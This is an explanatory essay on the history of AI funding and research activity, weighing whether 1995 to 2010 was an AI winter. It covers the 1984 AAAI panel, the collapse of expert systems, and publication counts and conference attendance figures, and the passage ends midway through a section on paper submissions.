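# Was 1995 to 2010 an AI winter? The evidence on funding, publications and research progress

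## What an AI winter is, who says this period was one, and how the claim can be tested

An AI winter is a sustained fall in interest in artificial intelligence (AI) and in funding for it, usually after a period of inflated expectations. AI is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to build systems with abilities people associate with human intelligence, such as learning and understanding language. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, describes AI as one of the most controversial subjects in computer science.

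Historians broadly agree that an AI winter began in the late 1980s, when a boom in commercial programs called expert systems collapsed, but accounts differ on whether it was over by about 1993 or lasted until about 2010. In *Semantic Web and Software Agents*, Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) collected published illustrations of AI history and found that they depict 1995 to 2010 as a winter, with little money, little public interest and hardly any breakthroughs. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen think this picture is wrong. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what one counts as AI and what one compares it with.

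### Symbolic AI and machine learning

In the early 1980s, "artificial intelligence" mostly meant symbolic AI, in which people write down facts, rules and logic as symbols and a program searches or reasons over them. An expert system is a symbolic program that applies rules from human specialists. A medical expert system might have the rule "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this organism". A doctor can read the rules and check why the program reached its answer, but someone has to write every rule.

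In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples and a method that fits the program's behaviour to them. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of layers of simple units. Training adjusts the weights on the connections between the units until the outputs match the examples. People usually can't extract explicit rules from the trained network. Probabilistic methods represent uncertainty with probabilities, and they overlap with machine learning because researchers usually estimate those probabilities from data.

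For a long time, "AI" mostly meant symbolic methods. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, examined the AI textbooks of the period for *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), a column in Communications of the ACM (Association for Computing Machinery). He found that the major ones covered only symbolic methods, and that one from 1983 dismissed learning in random networks in two sentences. Work on neural networks could therefore do well or badly without anyone recording it as news about AI.

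### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" goes back to a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. *AI Magazine* printed the transcript as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). Drew McDermott of Yale opened the session by describing deep unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He then sketched a worst case for 1989. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a large military programme, would collapse because its autonomous vehicles did not move. Japan's rival project, the Fifth Generation, would achieve nothing, and the Japanese government would get out of computing. Every start-up would fail, and big companies such as Texas Instruments would lose interest. There would be a backlash in which "you can't get money for anything connected with AI", and everybody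 would hurriedly rename their research projects.

McDermott told the audience that "some" called this condition the AI Winter, a play on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He did not think the scenario, or "even a milder version of it", was very likely, but he offered it as a reason for researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

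Later accounts disagree about who gave the warning, partly because two McDermotts sat on the panel. Haigh credits it to Drew McDermott, and the transcript confirms this. Some popular accounts credit John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who argued the other side. Others credit Marvin Minsky, who was not on the panel and was mentioned only because another speaker had met him at a seminar that week.

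John McDermott disputed the mechanism by which an AI winter is supposed to happen. He considered four things that buyers might be wrong about: what tasks AI programs can do, how much training their builders need, how many projects succeed, and how well the finished programs perform. In each case he thought a disappointed buyer would become better informed, and he saw no clear path from there to a cut in research money. An audience member objected that the companies with big AI budgets were often the ones training their staff from a book and a tutorial, and that these companies did have high hopes.

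Roger Schank of Yale explained how AI research would lose its funding. Large companies had set up AI groups, many of whose members had little training in the field. When the groups disappointed, the heads of those companies would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the research money would be cut. He considered the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". The transcript doesn't contain the chain reaction described in a popular retelling of the panel, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders.

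Schank also worried that the "dark ages" would come if people stopped doing science. That could happen in the middle of a boom, so it does not fit the later definition of a winter. An official of DARPA, the US defence research agency and the largest early funder of AI, had told him that the agency had more money than researchers to spend it on. Scientists were leaving for start-ups, and a former student told him that doomsday had already arrived because the conference had no content.

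The remaining panellists expected something milder. Ron Ohlander of DARPA foresaw a shake-out among companies, with government funding holding steady or even growing. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University suggested an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink a little but not burst. A man from a large company said his group of four was already trying to drop the term "AI" and to replace "expert systems" with "knowledge systems". This was in 1984, during the boom, so avoiding the name does not by itself prove a collapse.

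### Boom and collapse, 1983 to 1993

Much of the money came from governments afraid of falling behind. Japan's trade ministry set aside $850 million in 1981 for the Fifth Generation project, to build machines that could hold conversations, translate and reason. In the United States, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, presented the project as a grave economic threat. DARPA launched Strategic Computing in 1983, Britain started its Alvey programme, and European governments set up ESPRIT.

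Private investment followed, drawn by the simple promise of replacing scarce and expensive experts with packages of rules. Haigh describes how a "knowledge engineer" built such a package by interviewing the experts, drafting candidate rules, loading them into a ready-made reasoning program called a shell, and running test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert for a correction. The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into working configurations. Its first release had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, though another common account gives the same sum as the total over six years. By 1985, commercial investment had reached about $1 billion a year, according to the usual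 estimates cited in Senator (2026), *Implications for AI Research*.

The main problem with expert systems was upkeep. They were brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. They also could not learn, so people had to keep rewriting the rules as the world changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, which few companies could afford. Firms that sold empty shells had a related problem. Most of the cost of an expert system came from getting the knowledge out of the experts, so, as Senator explains, customers wanted a product that already contained it.

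The market for specialised AI hardware collapsed first. In 1987 companies lost their market for workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research, because ordinary workstations from firms such as Sun had caught up at a far lower price. At the end of that year DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, and it later shifted its computing research towards high-performance numerical work. By 1991 the Fifth Generation project had not met its goals. The *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a US government study from the early 1990s, concluded that cuts in the military budget had reduced AI research and development and moved it away from basic science. It also judged that companies were unlikely to make up the difference.

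Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the catastrophe was unfolding just as Drew McDermott had described it. The evidence, including Haigh's own, seems to me to fit that description a little less neatly.

The downturn was severe but fell short of the worst case. DARPA's work on speech recognition went well throughout, and the vehicle research it had paid for at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later projects. The four best-known expert-system firms in Senator's account (Teknowledge, Inference, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp) all lasted beyond 1995. The first to lose its independence was Carnegie Group, which a British company bought in 1998. Research grants became harder to get, as Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (2024), a later column in the same magazine, but they did not disappear.

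### Rival dates for the end

Published dates for the end of this winter differ by up to about twenty years. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on certifying machine-learning software, places the end by the close of the 1980s. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) dates the winter from 1987 to 1993. Wikipedia's article *AI winter* gave the same dates in October 2014 and still did in late 2023, when Haigh quoted them in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*; editors have since moved the end to 2000. Senator ends the winter in the mid-1990s and treats the 2000s as the era of big data. Haigh describes "a two-decade slump", which extends the winter to about 2010.

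These writers are partly dating different things. The early end dates mark the rise of machine learning, a new method. Haigh's later date marks the return of public attention, and he supports it with the falling share of books that mention AI and a long gap in Turing Awards, computer science's highest honour. Public attention can return fifteen years after a new method arrives, so 1993 and 2010 could both be correct end dates.

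Pitkäranta and Hyvönen set out to dispute the broadest claim for a long winter. They took sixteen illustrations of AI history from research papers, blogs and public presentations, graded the height of each curve from +10 (the hottest summer) to −10 (the coldest winter), and combined the results. This is good evidence of what people believe about the period but poor evidence of what happened in it, because the grades measure drawings. The scaling also stretches every curve until its lowest point reaches −10, so a mild dip in one drawing can count as much as a deep one in another. One of the illustrations comes from *A brief history of AI* (Toosi and colleagues, 2021), whose text dates the end of the second winter to the mid-1990s.

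Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's paper is about the Semantic Web, a project of the 2000s to give web pages meanings that software could reason about. They want historians to recognise it as a forgotten wave of AI. None of the sixteen illustrations includes it, which does suggest that the illustrators had a narrow idea of what belonged to the field.

Some prominent researchers rejected the gloomy view at the time. In 2002 Rodney Brooks, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained of "this stupid myth out there that AI has failed", and said AI was in use all around. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil said in 2005 that the winter was "long since over", and pointed to thousands of applications in use across every industry. Both men were talking about results, so their statements provide little evidence about funding. Brooks's complaint is also decent evidence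 that the field's reputation was still poor, because he would have had little reason to attack the myth if nobody believed it.

Announcements that an AI winter has ended need the same caution. *AI winter* lists several, including ones from 1988, 1999 and 2005. Raj Reddy, then president of AAAI, made the 1988 announcement just after the Lisp market had collapsed. People inside a field have reasons to sound optimistic, and at least one of these announcements came several years too early.

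Although Haigh describes the longest winter, he does not believe that research stopped. He summed up *Between the Booms* in a line under its title: "After people stopped caring, artificial intelligence got more interesting." He argues that the loss of faith in expert systems made room for other ideas, including robots that react directly to their surroundings and programs that reason with probabilities, and that AI became "more pluralistic" as a result. He also warns that teaching and research probably held up better than the decline in talk about AI suggests, and that this decline may not match experience outside the United States and Britain. In South Korea, for instance, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

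### Five tests

Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen define a winter as a period of reduced funding, interest and progress. The 2014 version of *AI winter* leaves out progress and describes a winter as primarily a collapse in how government officials and venture capitalists perceive AI. Under that definition, no discovery, however large, could show that a period was not a winter. Readers usually take the label to mean that research stalled as well, so it makes sense to test progress separately.

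Drew McDermott's scenario already covers money, companies and names. Adding the things that historians count and the things that engineers measure gives five tests.

| Test | Would support a winter | Would count against one |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Output falls or stagnates for years, even after counting work under other names | Output grows steadily, at least as fast as in the rest of computer science |
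| People | Conferences shrink, doctorates decline, researchers leave the field | New conferences open, and student and staff numbers hold or grow |
| Money | Main funders cut budgets for years, after inflation, and nobody replaces them | Budgets hold or rise, including money under other headings |
| Results | Scores on fixed tasks stop improving, and few new methods last | Scores keep improving, and later work builds on methods from the period |
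| Reputation | Researchers, firms and investors avoid the name AI | Firms and funders advertise their work as AI |

The word "sustained" in the definition matters because a bad year or a cancelled programme is common in any field that depends on grants. Calling 1995 to 2010 an AI winter requires evidence from most of those fifteen years, since a finding about 1996 doesn't show what happened in 2008.

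The measures also respond to changes at different speeds. A student who chose AI in 1986, at the height of the boom, might finish a doctorate in the early 1990s, after the jobs had gone. Papers appear some time after the grants that paid for them, and Haigh notes that major awards lag years behind research. A low count in 1995 may therefore reflect conditions in 1990 more than those in 1995, and a good result in 2010 may be partly due to funding from 2003.

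The five tests are also not independent. If a research group carries on as before but stops using the words "artificial intelligence", the reputation test correctly indicates a winter. A search for papers with those words in the title also indicates one, even though the group has published just as much. Reporting these results as two separate findings would count the same fact twice.

### The choice of baseline

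A baseline is the level from which we measure a rise or fall, and the choice of baseline can decide whether these years count as a winter. Suppose a field published 1,000 papers in 1986, 600 in 1995 and 900 in 2010, while computer science as a whole grew from 10,000 papers to 15,000 and then to 45,000. The field's output in 2010 was 10% below its 1986 peak but 50% above its 1995 level, and its share of computer science had fallen from 10% to 4% to 2%. A historian could accurately describe this as a long slump, a healthy recovery or a slow decline relative to the rest of computer science.

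Haigh has shown how to do the comparison properly for an earlier period, 1974 to 1980, which many accounts call the first AI winter. He checked that claim against the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM itself grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART's share of its membership must have more than tripled, reaching one member in eleven. Because SIGART grew both in absolute numbers and relative to computing as a whole, the choice of baseline made no difference. Membership is only a proxy, and Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories that depended on DARPA money may well have suffered, but it is hard to see a broad winter in these figures.

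For 1995 to 2010, comparing activity with the 1980s peak and comparing it with the previous year may well give different answers, so anyone who calls the period a winter has to say which baseline they mean. The best argument for using the 1980s peak is that "winter" describes a level of activity. A young researcher looking for a post in 1998 would have cared how many posts there were compared with 1986, and a 3% rise since the previous year would have been little comfort. The argument against it is that commercial interest had inflated the peak. By 1984 the AAAI meeting was starting to feel like a trade show, and Schank was asking for a second conference without booths or tutorials. Some of the fall after 1986 came from salespeople leaving, which a scientist might have welcomed. A field that grows every year from a low point also looks more like one in recovery than one in winter, even if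 it takes twenty years to regain its earlier peak.

Comparing AI with computer science as a whole tests whether computer scientists had turned to other topics. The growth of the web and commercial computing could have reduced AI's share of the field without AI itself shrinking. A falling share is therefore weak evidence for a winter if AI's totals were rising, but strong evidence if they were falling too.

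*Caveats for the use of Web of Science Core Collection* (2021) examines a jump in a widely used database of research papers, where the number of publications on AI at least doubled in 1991. Much of the jump occurred because many older records lack the abstracts and keywords that a topic search looks through. A comparison of the 1990s with the 1980s that ignores this will overstate the growth in AI research.

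### The name, the subfield and the field

"AI winter" can mean that the name "artificial intelligence" fell out of favor, that one subfield declined, or that AI research as a whole declined. Much of the disagreement about 1995 to 2010 comes from treating evidence about one of these as evidence about another.

Toosi and colleagues report that the second winter was harsh enough to make researchers avoid the term "artificial intelligence" and use titles such as "informatics" or "analytics" instead. According to Haigh, the basic idea of the expert system survived in industry in the 1990s under the name "business logic". An unpopular name can do real harm to a field, because students and investors go by names, but it does not show that less work was going on.

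Subfields of AI can rise and decline at different times. Neural networks had a revival in the mid-1980s, shortly before expert systems collapsed. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe AI as a shifting portfolio of techniques and its history as many overlapping hype cycles, which would explain why optimism and disappointment so often occur in the same year. On this view, the collapse of expert systems was a winter for that subfield, and it came to be seen as a winter for AI as a whole because expert systems were the part of AI most people had heard of in 1987.

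Any judgment of research as a whole depends on which work is included, and either side can choose a definition that favors its answer. A search for the phrase "artificial intelligence" misses researchers who had stopped using it, so it can exaggerate a decline. Including every paper on statistics or pattern recognition, because such methods are now called AI, can hide one. The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, whose work Haigh draws on, has argued that pattern recognition was a largely distinct research community from early on. Many of its members worked in engineering schools and had never used the name AI, so they were not among those who dropped it.

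Speech recognition shows how hard it is to decide what counts as AI. In the 1970s DARPA ran its speech programme as an AI initiative. At IBM, a group under Fred Jelinek worked on the same problem with statistical models, and nobody there thought of it as AI. The statistical approach won, and its success in the 1990s belongs in a history of progress on tasks that AI researchers had set themselves. But a count of people who called themselves AI researchers would leave out most of Jelinek's group.

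## Counting papers: what publication databases show

Between 1996 and 2010, the yearly number of AI papers grew in almost every database that researchers have searched, mostly by 8% to 18% a year. One prominent count falls after 2006, largely because its database stopped indexing a major series of conference books. These counts are easy to misread because they depend on which papers are classed as AI, and a careless choice would leave out work like that of Jelinek's speech group.

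### How a paper comes to count as AI

The simplest method is to search for the phrase "artificial intelligence". *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault et al., 2018), a collection of statistics published from Stanford University, uses this method on the titles, abstracts and keywords of papers in Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier. The search misses papers whose authors avoided the phrase, unless Scopus added it as a keyword.

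The loss can be very large. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* (Liu, Shapira and Yue, 2021) ran four published search methods on the same journal articles in Web of Science, Scopus's main rival, from January 2010 to May 2020. Searching for just "artificial intelligence" returned 13,310 articles. The paper's own method, which combines a long list of terms with a subject category, returned 337,174, about 25 times as many. Searching for "AI" doesn't help, because it also stands for avian influenza, active ingredient and artificial insemination.

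Building a good list of terms takes some work. Liu and colleagues began with papers that were clearly about AI, including everything in 19 specialist journals, and collected the keywords that came up most often. They chose ten core terms, among them "machine learning", "neural net" and "expert system". For each other candidate they then calculated a hit ratio:

hit ratio = papers that contain both the candidate and a core term ÷ all papers that contain the candidate

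They accepted candidates above 70% and rejected those below 30%. For those in between, they read 25 abstracts that the core terms had missed and judged whether most were about AI. "Perceptron", an early kind of neural network, passed with 86%. "Computer vision" (29%), "speech recognition" (20%) and "hidden Markov model" (15%), the statistical method behind most speech recognisers of the 1990s, all failed.

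Those rejections matter for 1995 to 2010 because much AI research in that period fell under these headings. The hit ratios also come from papers published since 2010, when "machine learning" was becoming a fashionable label. The list therefore probably finds a smaller share of earlier work than of later work, which would make growth look steeper than it was. The subject category partly corrects this, but only for papers in AI journals.

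WIPO (2019), the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property, made the opposite choice and included hidden Markov models, fuzzy logic and logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, in its list. When Liu and colleagues searched Web of Science for these three terms, they found 195,477 articles, of which only about 4% were in computer science. The largest groups were in public health and medicine, and few of those papers had much to do with AI.

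Counting by subject category avoids the problem of wording. Web of Science assigns whole journals and conference series to categories such as "Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence", so the count includes papers in those venues that avoid the term but misses a speech paper in an acoustics journal. A database's coverage of journals and proceedings can affect the count as much as the definition does. *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (2022) started with 2.74 million papers that used at least one of 594 AI terms, drawn from Microsoft Academic Graph, a very broad catalogue. Restricting the set to the years 1971 to 2017 and to venues that Web of Science covers left only 1.09 million.

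Researchers can also count every paper at a fixed list of conferences. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counted 106,622 papers at 13 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024. This method also doesn't depend on which words authors use in their papers. But the list reflects a present-day view of which conferences lead the field. It has no specialist speech or robotics conference, and it includes the International Conference on Learning Representations, which began only in 2013.

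Absolute numbers mean little because counting papers involves so many choices. Shoham and colleagues also published counts that Elsevier had prepared using about 800 keywords and a trained classifier to remove false matches. They noted that these figures were about twice those in the previous year's AI Index and about half those in a Chinese report based on Web of Science, so the highest of the three counts was about four times the lowest. The counts from the four methods that Liu and colleagues compared differed by a factor of 40.

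Growth rates are more reliable than levels. If a search always finds the same fraction of AI papers, its count grows at the same rate as the field, however small the fraction. A change in that fraction distorts the growth rate. Suppose 40% of AI papers used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1990 and only 20% in 2000, while the true number of papers doubled from 5,000 to 10,000. A search for the phrase would return 2,000 papers in both years, and the field would seem not to have grown. Relabelling therefore makes phrase counts understate growth, so growth in such a count is fairly strong evidence against a winter.

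### Growth from 1996 to 2010

With the phrase search, Shoham and colleagues found that the yearly number of AI papers in Scopus rose 8-fold between 1996 and 2017, while computer science as a whole rose 6-fold. Over 21 years, the average yearly growth is

- for AI, 8^(1/21) − 1 = 10.4%
- for computer science, 6^(1/21) − 1 = 8.9%

AI's size relative to computer science rose by one third (a factor of 8/6). Its growth relative to the rest of computer science was slightly greater, because most AI papers are also counted as computer science papers.

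These years include the early part of the boom in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), which took off around 2012. At constant growth rates, the number of AI papers would have reached four times its 1996 level by 2010, and the number of computer science papers 3.3 times. Growth was not constant, though, so answering the question requires data that show the earlier years separately.

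WIPO also searched Scopus, using a much broader list of terms. The number of AI papers in its series grew by an average of 8% a year from 1996 to 2001 and 18% a year from 2002 to 2007. If growth from 2001 to 2002 was between those two rates, output in 2007 was 3.6 to 4 times the 1996 level, compared with about three times under constant growth of 10.4% a year. WIPO's summary dates the start of the boom in AI papers to "around 2001", in the middle of the supposed winter.

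The AI Index (2021), using Elsevier's classification, reported that AI's share of all peer-reviewed papers in Scopus was 0.82% in 2000, 1.3% in 2011 and 3.8% in 2019. The number of AI papers grew nearly 12-fold from 2000 to 2019, while their share grew 4.6-fold, which implies that the total number of papers grew about 2.6-fold, or 5% a year. If that 5% was steady, the number of AI papers grew about 2.75-fold between 2000 and 2011, or close to 10% a year.

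Other databases give similar results. The number of AI conference papers in Microsoft Academic Graph grew fourfold from 2000 to 2019. The 2019 figure was only 1.09 times the 2010 figure, so the number must have grown about 3.7-fold by 2010. Liu and colleagues counted 36,000 AI journal articles in Web of Science for 2000–2004 and 58,900 for 2005–2009. In PubMed, the main database of medical research, *Mapping the Bibliometrics Landscape of AI in Medicine* counted 1,614 AI-related studies in 2000 and nearly four times as many within a decade.

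| Papers counted | Years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Scopus, broad list of terms | 1996–2001 | 8% |
| Scopus, broad list of terms | 2002–2007 | 18% |
| Scopus, Elsevier's classification | 2000–2011 | about 10% (estimated from shares) |
| Microsoft Academic Graph, conference papers | 2000–2010 | about 14% |
| Web of Science, journal articles | 2000–2004 to 2005–2009 | about 10% |
| PubMed, medical studies | 2000–2010 | just under 15% |

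The databases show different trends after 2010. In WIPO's series, publications grew more slowly during the deep-learning boom (5.6% a year between 2012 and 2017) than during the supposed winter. But AI's share of Scopus papers almost tripled between 2011 and 2019, and Liu and colleagues also found faster growth in journal articles. Li and colleagues found steady growth in all five of their subfields from 2000 and a sharp acceleration after 2015.

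The 2000s may look quiet today partly because of how fast the best-known conferences grew afterward. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five of them in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, or about 26% growth a year. One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the true rate was somewhat lower. Growth of 10% a year doubles a field's output in a little over seven years, though it looks modest by comparison.

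It is less clear that AI outgrew the rest of computer science before 2010, since a gain of one third over 21 years could have come entirely in the last few. Some evidence suggests that AI at least kept up. Fiala, Šubelj and colleagues (2015), in *Do PageRank-based author rankings outperform simple citation counts?*, plotted yearly papers in three Web of Science categories (AI, software engineering, and theory and methods) and found that all three followed a similar path, with publishing rising sharply after 2000. This meets the papers test's requirement of steady growth. The test also requires AI to grow as fast as computing in general, and the evidence on that for these years is thin but mildly favourable.

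Growth was also uneven between countries. In the Web of Science series of Liu and colleagues, researchers based in the United States produced roughly a third of the world's AI articles at the end of the 1990s and roughly a fifth from 2009. If world output grew by 10% a year between those dates, American output grew by just under 5% a year. Britain's share fell from nearly 11% in the early 2000s to just under 7% in the 2010s, while China passed Britain in 2003 and the United States in 2011. Much of the writing about the AI winter is American, and someone who followed only American research would have seen much slower growth than the world totals suggest.

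### The fall after 2006

The most winter-like drop in any of these counts appears in the Web of Science data of Fiala and colleagues, who downloaded 179,510 records in the AI category, covering 1964 to 2013. Yearly output rose from a few dozen papers at the start to almost 17,000 in 2006, then dropped steeply.

Fiala and colleagues suggest that shrinking government budgets before the financial crisis may have contributed to the fall in counted papers, but they attribute it mainly to a change in what Web of Science indexed. Among other changes, its main science index stopped covering the "Lecture Notes" series, in which many computing conferences publish their proceedings. These papers still appeared each year but were no longer counted.

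Three further details support this explanation. Publications also fell in software engineering and in theory and methods, which a collapse of interest in AI would not explain. The fall came too early to be a result of the financial crisis, which began in 2007, because papers appear some time after the grants that pay for them. Liu and colleagues, who used the same index but left out conference proceedings, found continuous growth through these years.

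The Lecture Notes papers may have distorted the rise as well as the fall. If their number was growing quickly before 2006, part of the rapid increase after 2000 came from one publisher's book series. The journal-only figure of 10% a year is a more reliable measure of the decade's growth than the steep rise to 17,000.

Paper counts based on lists of conferences can also show false dips. Li and colleagues found a drop in one subfield in 2012 and traced it to a conference that did not take place that year. The subfield contained only two conferences, and one of them, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, met every second year until 2015. Any count that relies on it for 1995 to 2010 will rise and fall with its schedule.

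### The Chinese spike around 2008

Elsevier's counts for the 2018 AI Index show a sudden rise in Chinese AI papers around 2008, followed by a drop. Shoham and colleagues speculate that government programmes caused the rise, particularly a national science and technology plan for 2006 to 2020 that provided money and incentives for research. They also speculate that a European research programme may explain a smaller rise in Europe between 2008 and 2010. The Chinese rise and drop would also appear if the database had added a large batch of conference proceedings and later removed some of them.

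Whatever its cause, the spike exaggerates growth during the supposed winter if a series ends in 2008, and makes a series that starts in 2008 show stagnation or even decline. The lack of growth in conference papers in Microsoft Academic Graph after 2010 may be partly due to the spike, because East Asia had been the largest source of those papers since 2004.

Multi-year totals are less sensitive to a spike. In Liu and colleagues' five-year totals, output rose by 64% from 2000–2004 to 2005–2009 and by a further 75% in 2010–2014. A temporary rise in Chinese papers could not have produced both increases.

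### The missing 1980s

Most of these series start too late to test the strongest version of the winter claim, in which AI research shrank after the 1980s boom and stayed small. The 2018 AI Index begins in 1996 because Elsevier staff advised that Scopus was most reliable for papers published after 1995. The Scopus shares and the count of 13 conferences begin in 2000. Liu and colleagues begin in 1991, when their count jumps artificially because older Web of Science records are missing abstracts. If output had halved between 1987 and 1995 and then begun to recover, a graph starting in 1996 would show only the recovery.

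Three series do reach back far enough. WIPO's begins in 1960, and its figures for individual methods show the boom. Papers on logic programming, a category in which WIPO includes expert systems, rose from 208 in 1982 to 2,986 in 1985, a rate of growth no field could sustain for long. WIPO reports that machine learning papers grew moderately from 1985 until 2002, then by 25% a year until 2005.

Fiala and colleagues' series begins in 1964 and uses a subject category, so it is not affected by the missing abstracts that distort topic searches before 1991. They describe a gradual increase up to 2006 and mention no slump around 1990. Even if there was a brief, unreported dip, yearly output by the mid-2000s was higher than at any time in the 1980s. Judged by the number of papers, then, the mid-2000s were not a winter, even compared with the 1980s peak.

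*A brief network analysis of Artificial Intelligence publication* (Li, Liu and Deng, 2013) goes back furthest, to 1940, using the digital library of the engineering society IEEE. A search for "AI", "data mining", "natural language processing" and synonyms returned 610,051 papers, about a sixth of the library. The paper reports a steady exponential rise that historical events hardly affected.

This is weak evidence. A search that takes in one engineering paper in six has probably swept up a lot of work that few people would call AI. The manuscript is also unfinished, with several results marked "to be added", and its formula for yearly output cannot be right:

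papers = 1.156 × exp(year − 1935.596)

Under this formula, the number of papers would multiply by 2.7 every year and exceed 10^32 by 2010. The formula is presumably missing a scaling factor. The description of a smooth upward curve may still be accurate, but the formula can't be used to estimate a growth rate.

### Whether more papers mean more research

Some growth in AI papers would have occurred in these years even if AI research had stood still, because scientists everywhere were publishing more and databases were covering more journals. AI's share of all papers allows for both effects, since they also raise the total. That share rose by nearly 60% between 2000 and 2011, or about 4% a year. AI research therefore advanced even by this measure, which is more cautious than the 10% growth in papers.

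A count also gives a trivial paper the same weight as a major one. Shoham and colleagues warn that their Scopus figures include papers "of all qualities and relevances to AI". Much of the world's growth came from China, where 21.5% of the AI articles in Liu and colleagues' series have never been cited, compared with 11.9% in the United States, partly because more of the Chinese articles are recent and have had less time to be cited. China's share of articles among the world's most-cited 10% rose from 9.3% for 2000–2004 to 10.2% for 2005–2009, so quality did not visibly fall as quantity grew.

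Some of the additional papers applied AI to other subjects. When Liu and colleagues searched Web of Science for the phrase "artificial intelligence", fewer than four in ten of the 24,807 results belonged to the computing and robotics categories, and many described uses in particular industries. A hospital team that trained an existing neural network on patient records in 2005, for example, would have raised the count but contributed little to AI as a science. Papers like this make the figures less useful as a measure of new ideas, but no less useful as a measure of interest, since people in other fields had no reason to borrow methods they thought had failed.

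The topics researchers worked on also changed a lot, which the totals don't show. In *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022) grouped topics that tended to appear together in 257,000 papers from the open catalogue OpenAlex, published between 1990 and early 2022. They scored each group on centrality (how strongly it was connected to other topics) and density (how strongly its own topics were connected to each other). They called a group that scored high on both a "motor" theme.

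Expert systems were in decline in every period from 1990 onwards. Reasoning and software agents were a motor theme (one that is well developed and central to the field) from 1995 to 2004, genetic algorithms (programs that improve solutions by imitating evolution) from 1995 to 2009, and data mining from 2005. The field had at least one such theme throughout 1995 to 2010, although few of them had been famous in 1985.

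Belfiore and colleagues label machine learning as in "decline" for 2005–2009. The label measures a topic's position among other topics, so it doesn't mean that fewer papers appeared. Their selection of papers is also tilted towards recent years, because two of their four search phrases, "deep learning" and "data science", were rare before 2010.

Together, the series rule out a worldwide contraction of AI research between 1996 and 2010 and make a long stagnation very unlikely. They do not show whether grants became harder to win, companies stopped advertising their products as AI, or the public lost interest. There is good evidence that public interest did fall. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) measured the share of news articles from 1986 to 2016 that discussed AI. The share fell from the start of the 1987 winter to its lowest point in 1995, and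 did not begin to rise sharply until late 2009.

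## Counting researchers: conferences, doctorates and courses

Conference attendance provides the strongest numerical evidence for a winter after 1995. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, reported that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Those dates match the long winter almost exactly, although the number of AI papers grew through most of the same years. Much of the fall came from business visitors leaving, and much of the recovery was at specialist conferences. But the general conferences also lost a good part of their research attendance in the late 1990s.

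### Who came to the 1980s conferences

About 800 researchers attended the first AAAI conference in 1980, as Mazzetti, Tenenbaum and colleagues recalled in *AAAI-86*. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* (Stone, 1987) put attendance in 1986 at about 5,100, with 110 exhibitors across 80,000 square feet. Attendance grew more than sixfold in six years, faster than universities could have trained new researchers.

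Clancey and Mazzetti, in *AAAI News*, counted 5,588 paying visitors, 1,731 exhibitor staff and 185 members of the press at the society's 1988 meeting. Only 14% of attendees described themselves as research scientists, and another 8% as deans, professors or teachers. If those shares apply to the paying visitors, the two groups together would number about 1,230 people. Managers made up 13%, engineers 13% and programmers or analysts 10.5%. The conference also filled 4,300 seats at tutorials, so many visitors had probably come to learn the basics.

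The figure of 1,230 is probably too low, because the published occupations leave out about a quarter of attendees, and some of the engineers must have worked in research laboratories. A generous upper limit is the 43% who worked in "research, education, consultants", or about 2,400 people. Even by that count, most of the paying visitors at the height of the boom came from outside research.

The date of the peak is also slightly uncertain, because the 1988 figure is higher than Stone's figure for 1986. Combined attendance could still have peaked in 1986 if other meetings shrank, or if the 1986 total in Haigh's data included exhibitors' staff. Including staff and press would raise the 1988 total by a third.

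The business visitors left quickly. AAAI's accounts show that its surplus from exhibits fell from $380,086 in 1987 to $11,093 in 1992, and its surplus from tutorials fell from $594,434 to $87,283. According to the council minutes in AAAI (1993), exhibit revenue had since "plummeted" as industry turned to other things, and far fewer people were submitting papers to the society's conference on commercial applications. The society was in no danger, because its reserves had grown from $4.4 million to $7.0 million over those five years, helped by investment income.

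Most of this happened before 1995. It explains much of the gap between the 1986 peak and the 1990s, but not why attendance kept falling until 1999.

### Paper submissions to the general conferences

Paper submissions measure research interest better than conference attendance does, because attendance includes salespeople, who rarely write papers. Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues (1986) reported 817 submissions to AAAI-86, about twice as many as in 1984. AAAI received 400 submissions in 1999.

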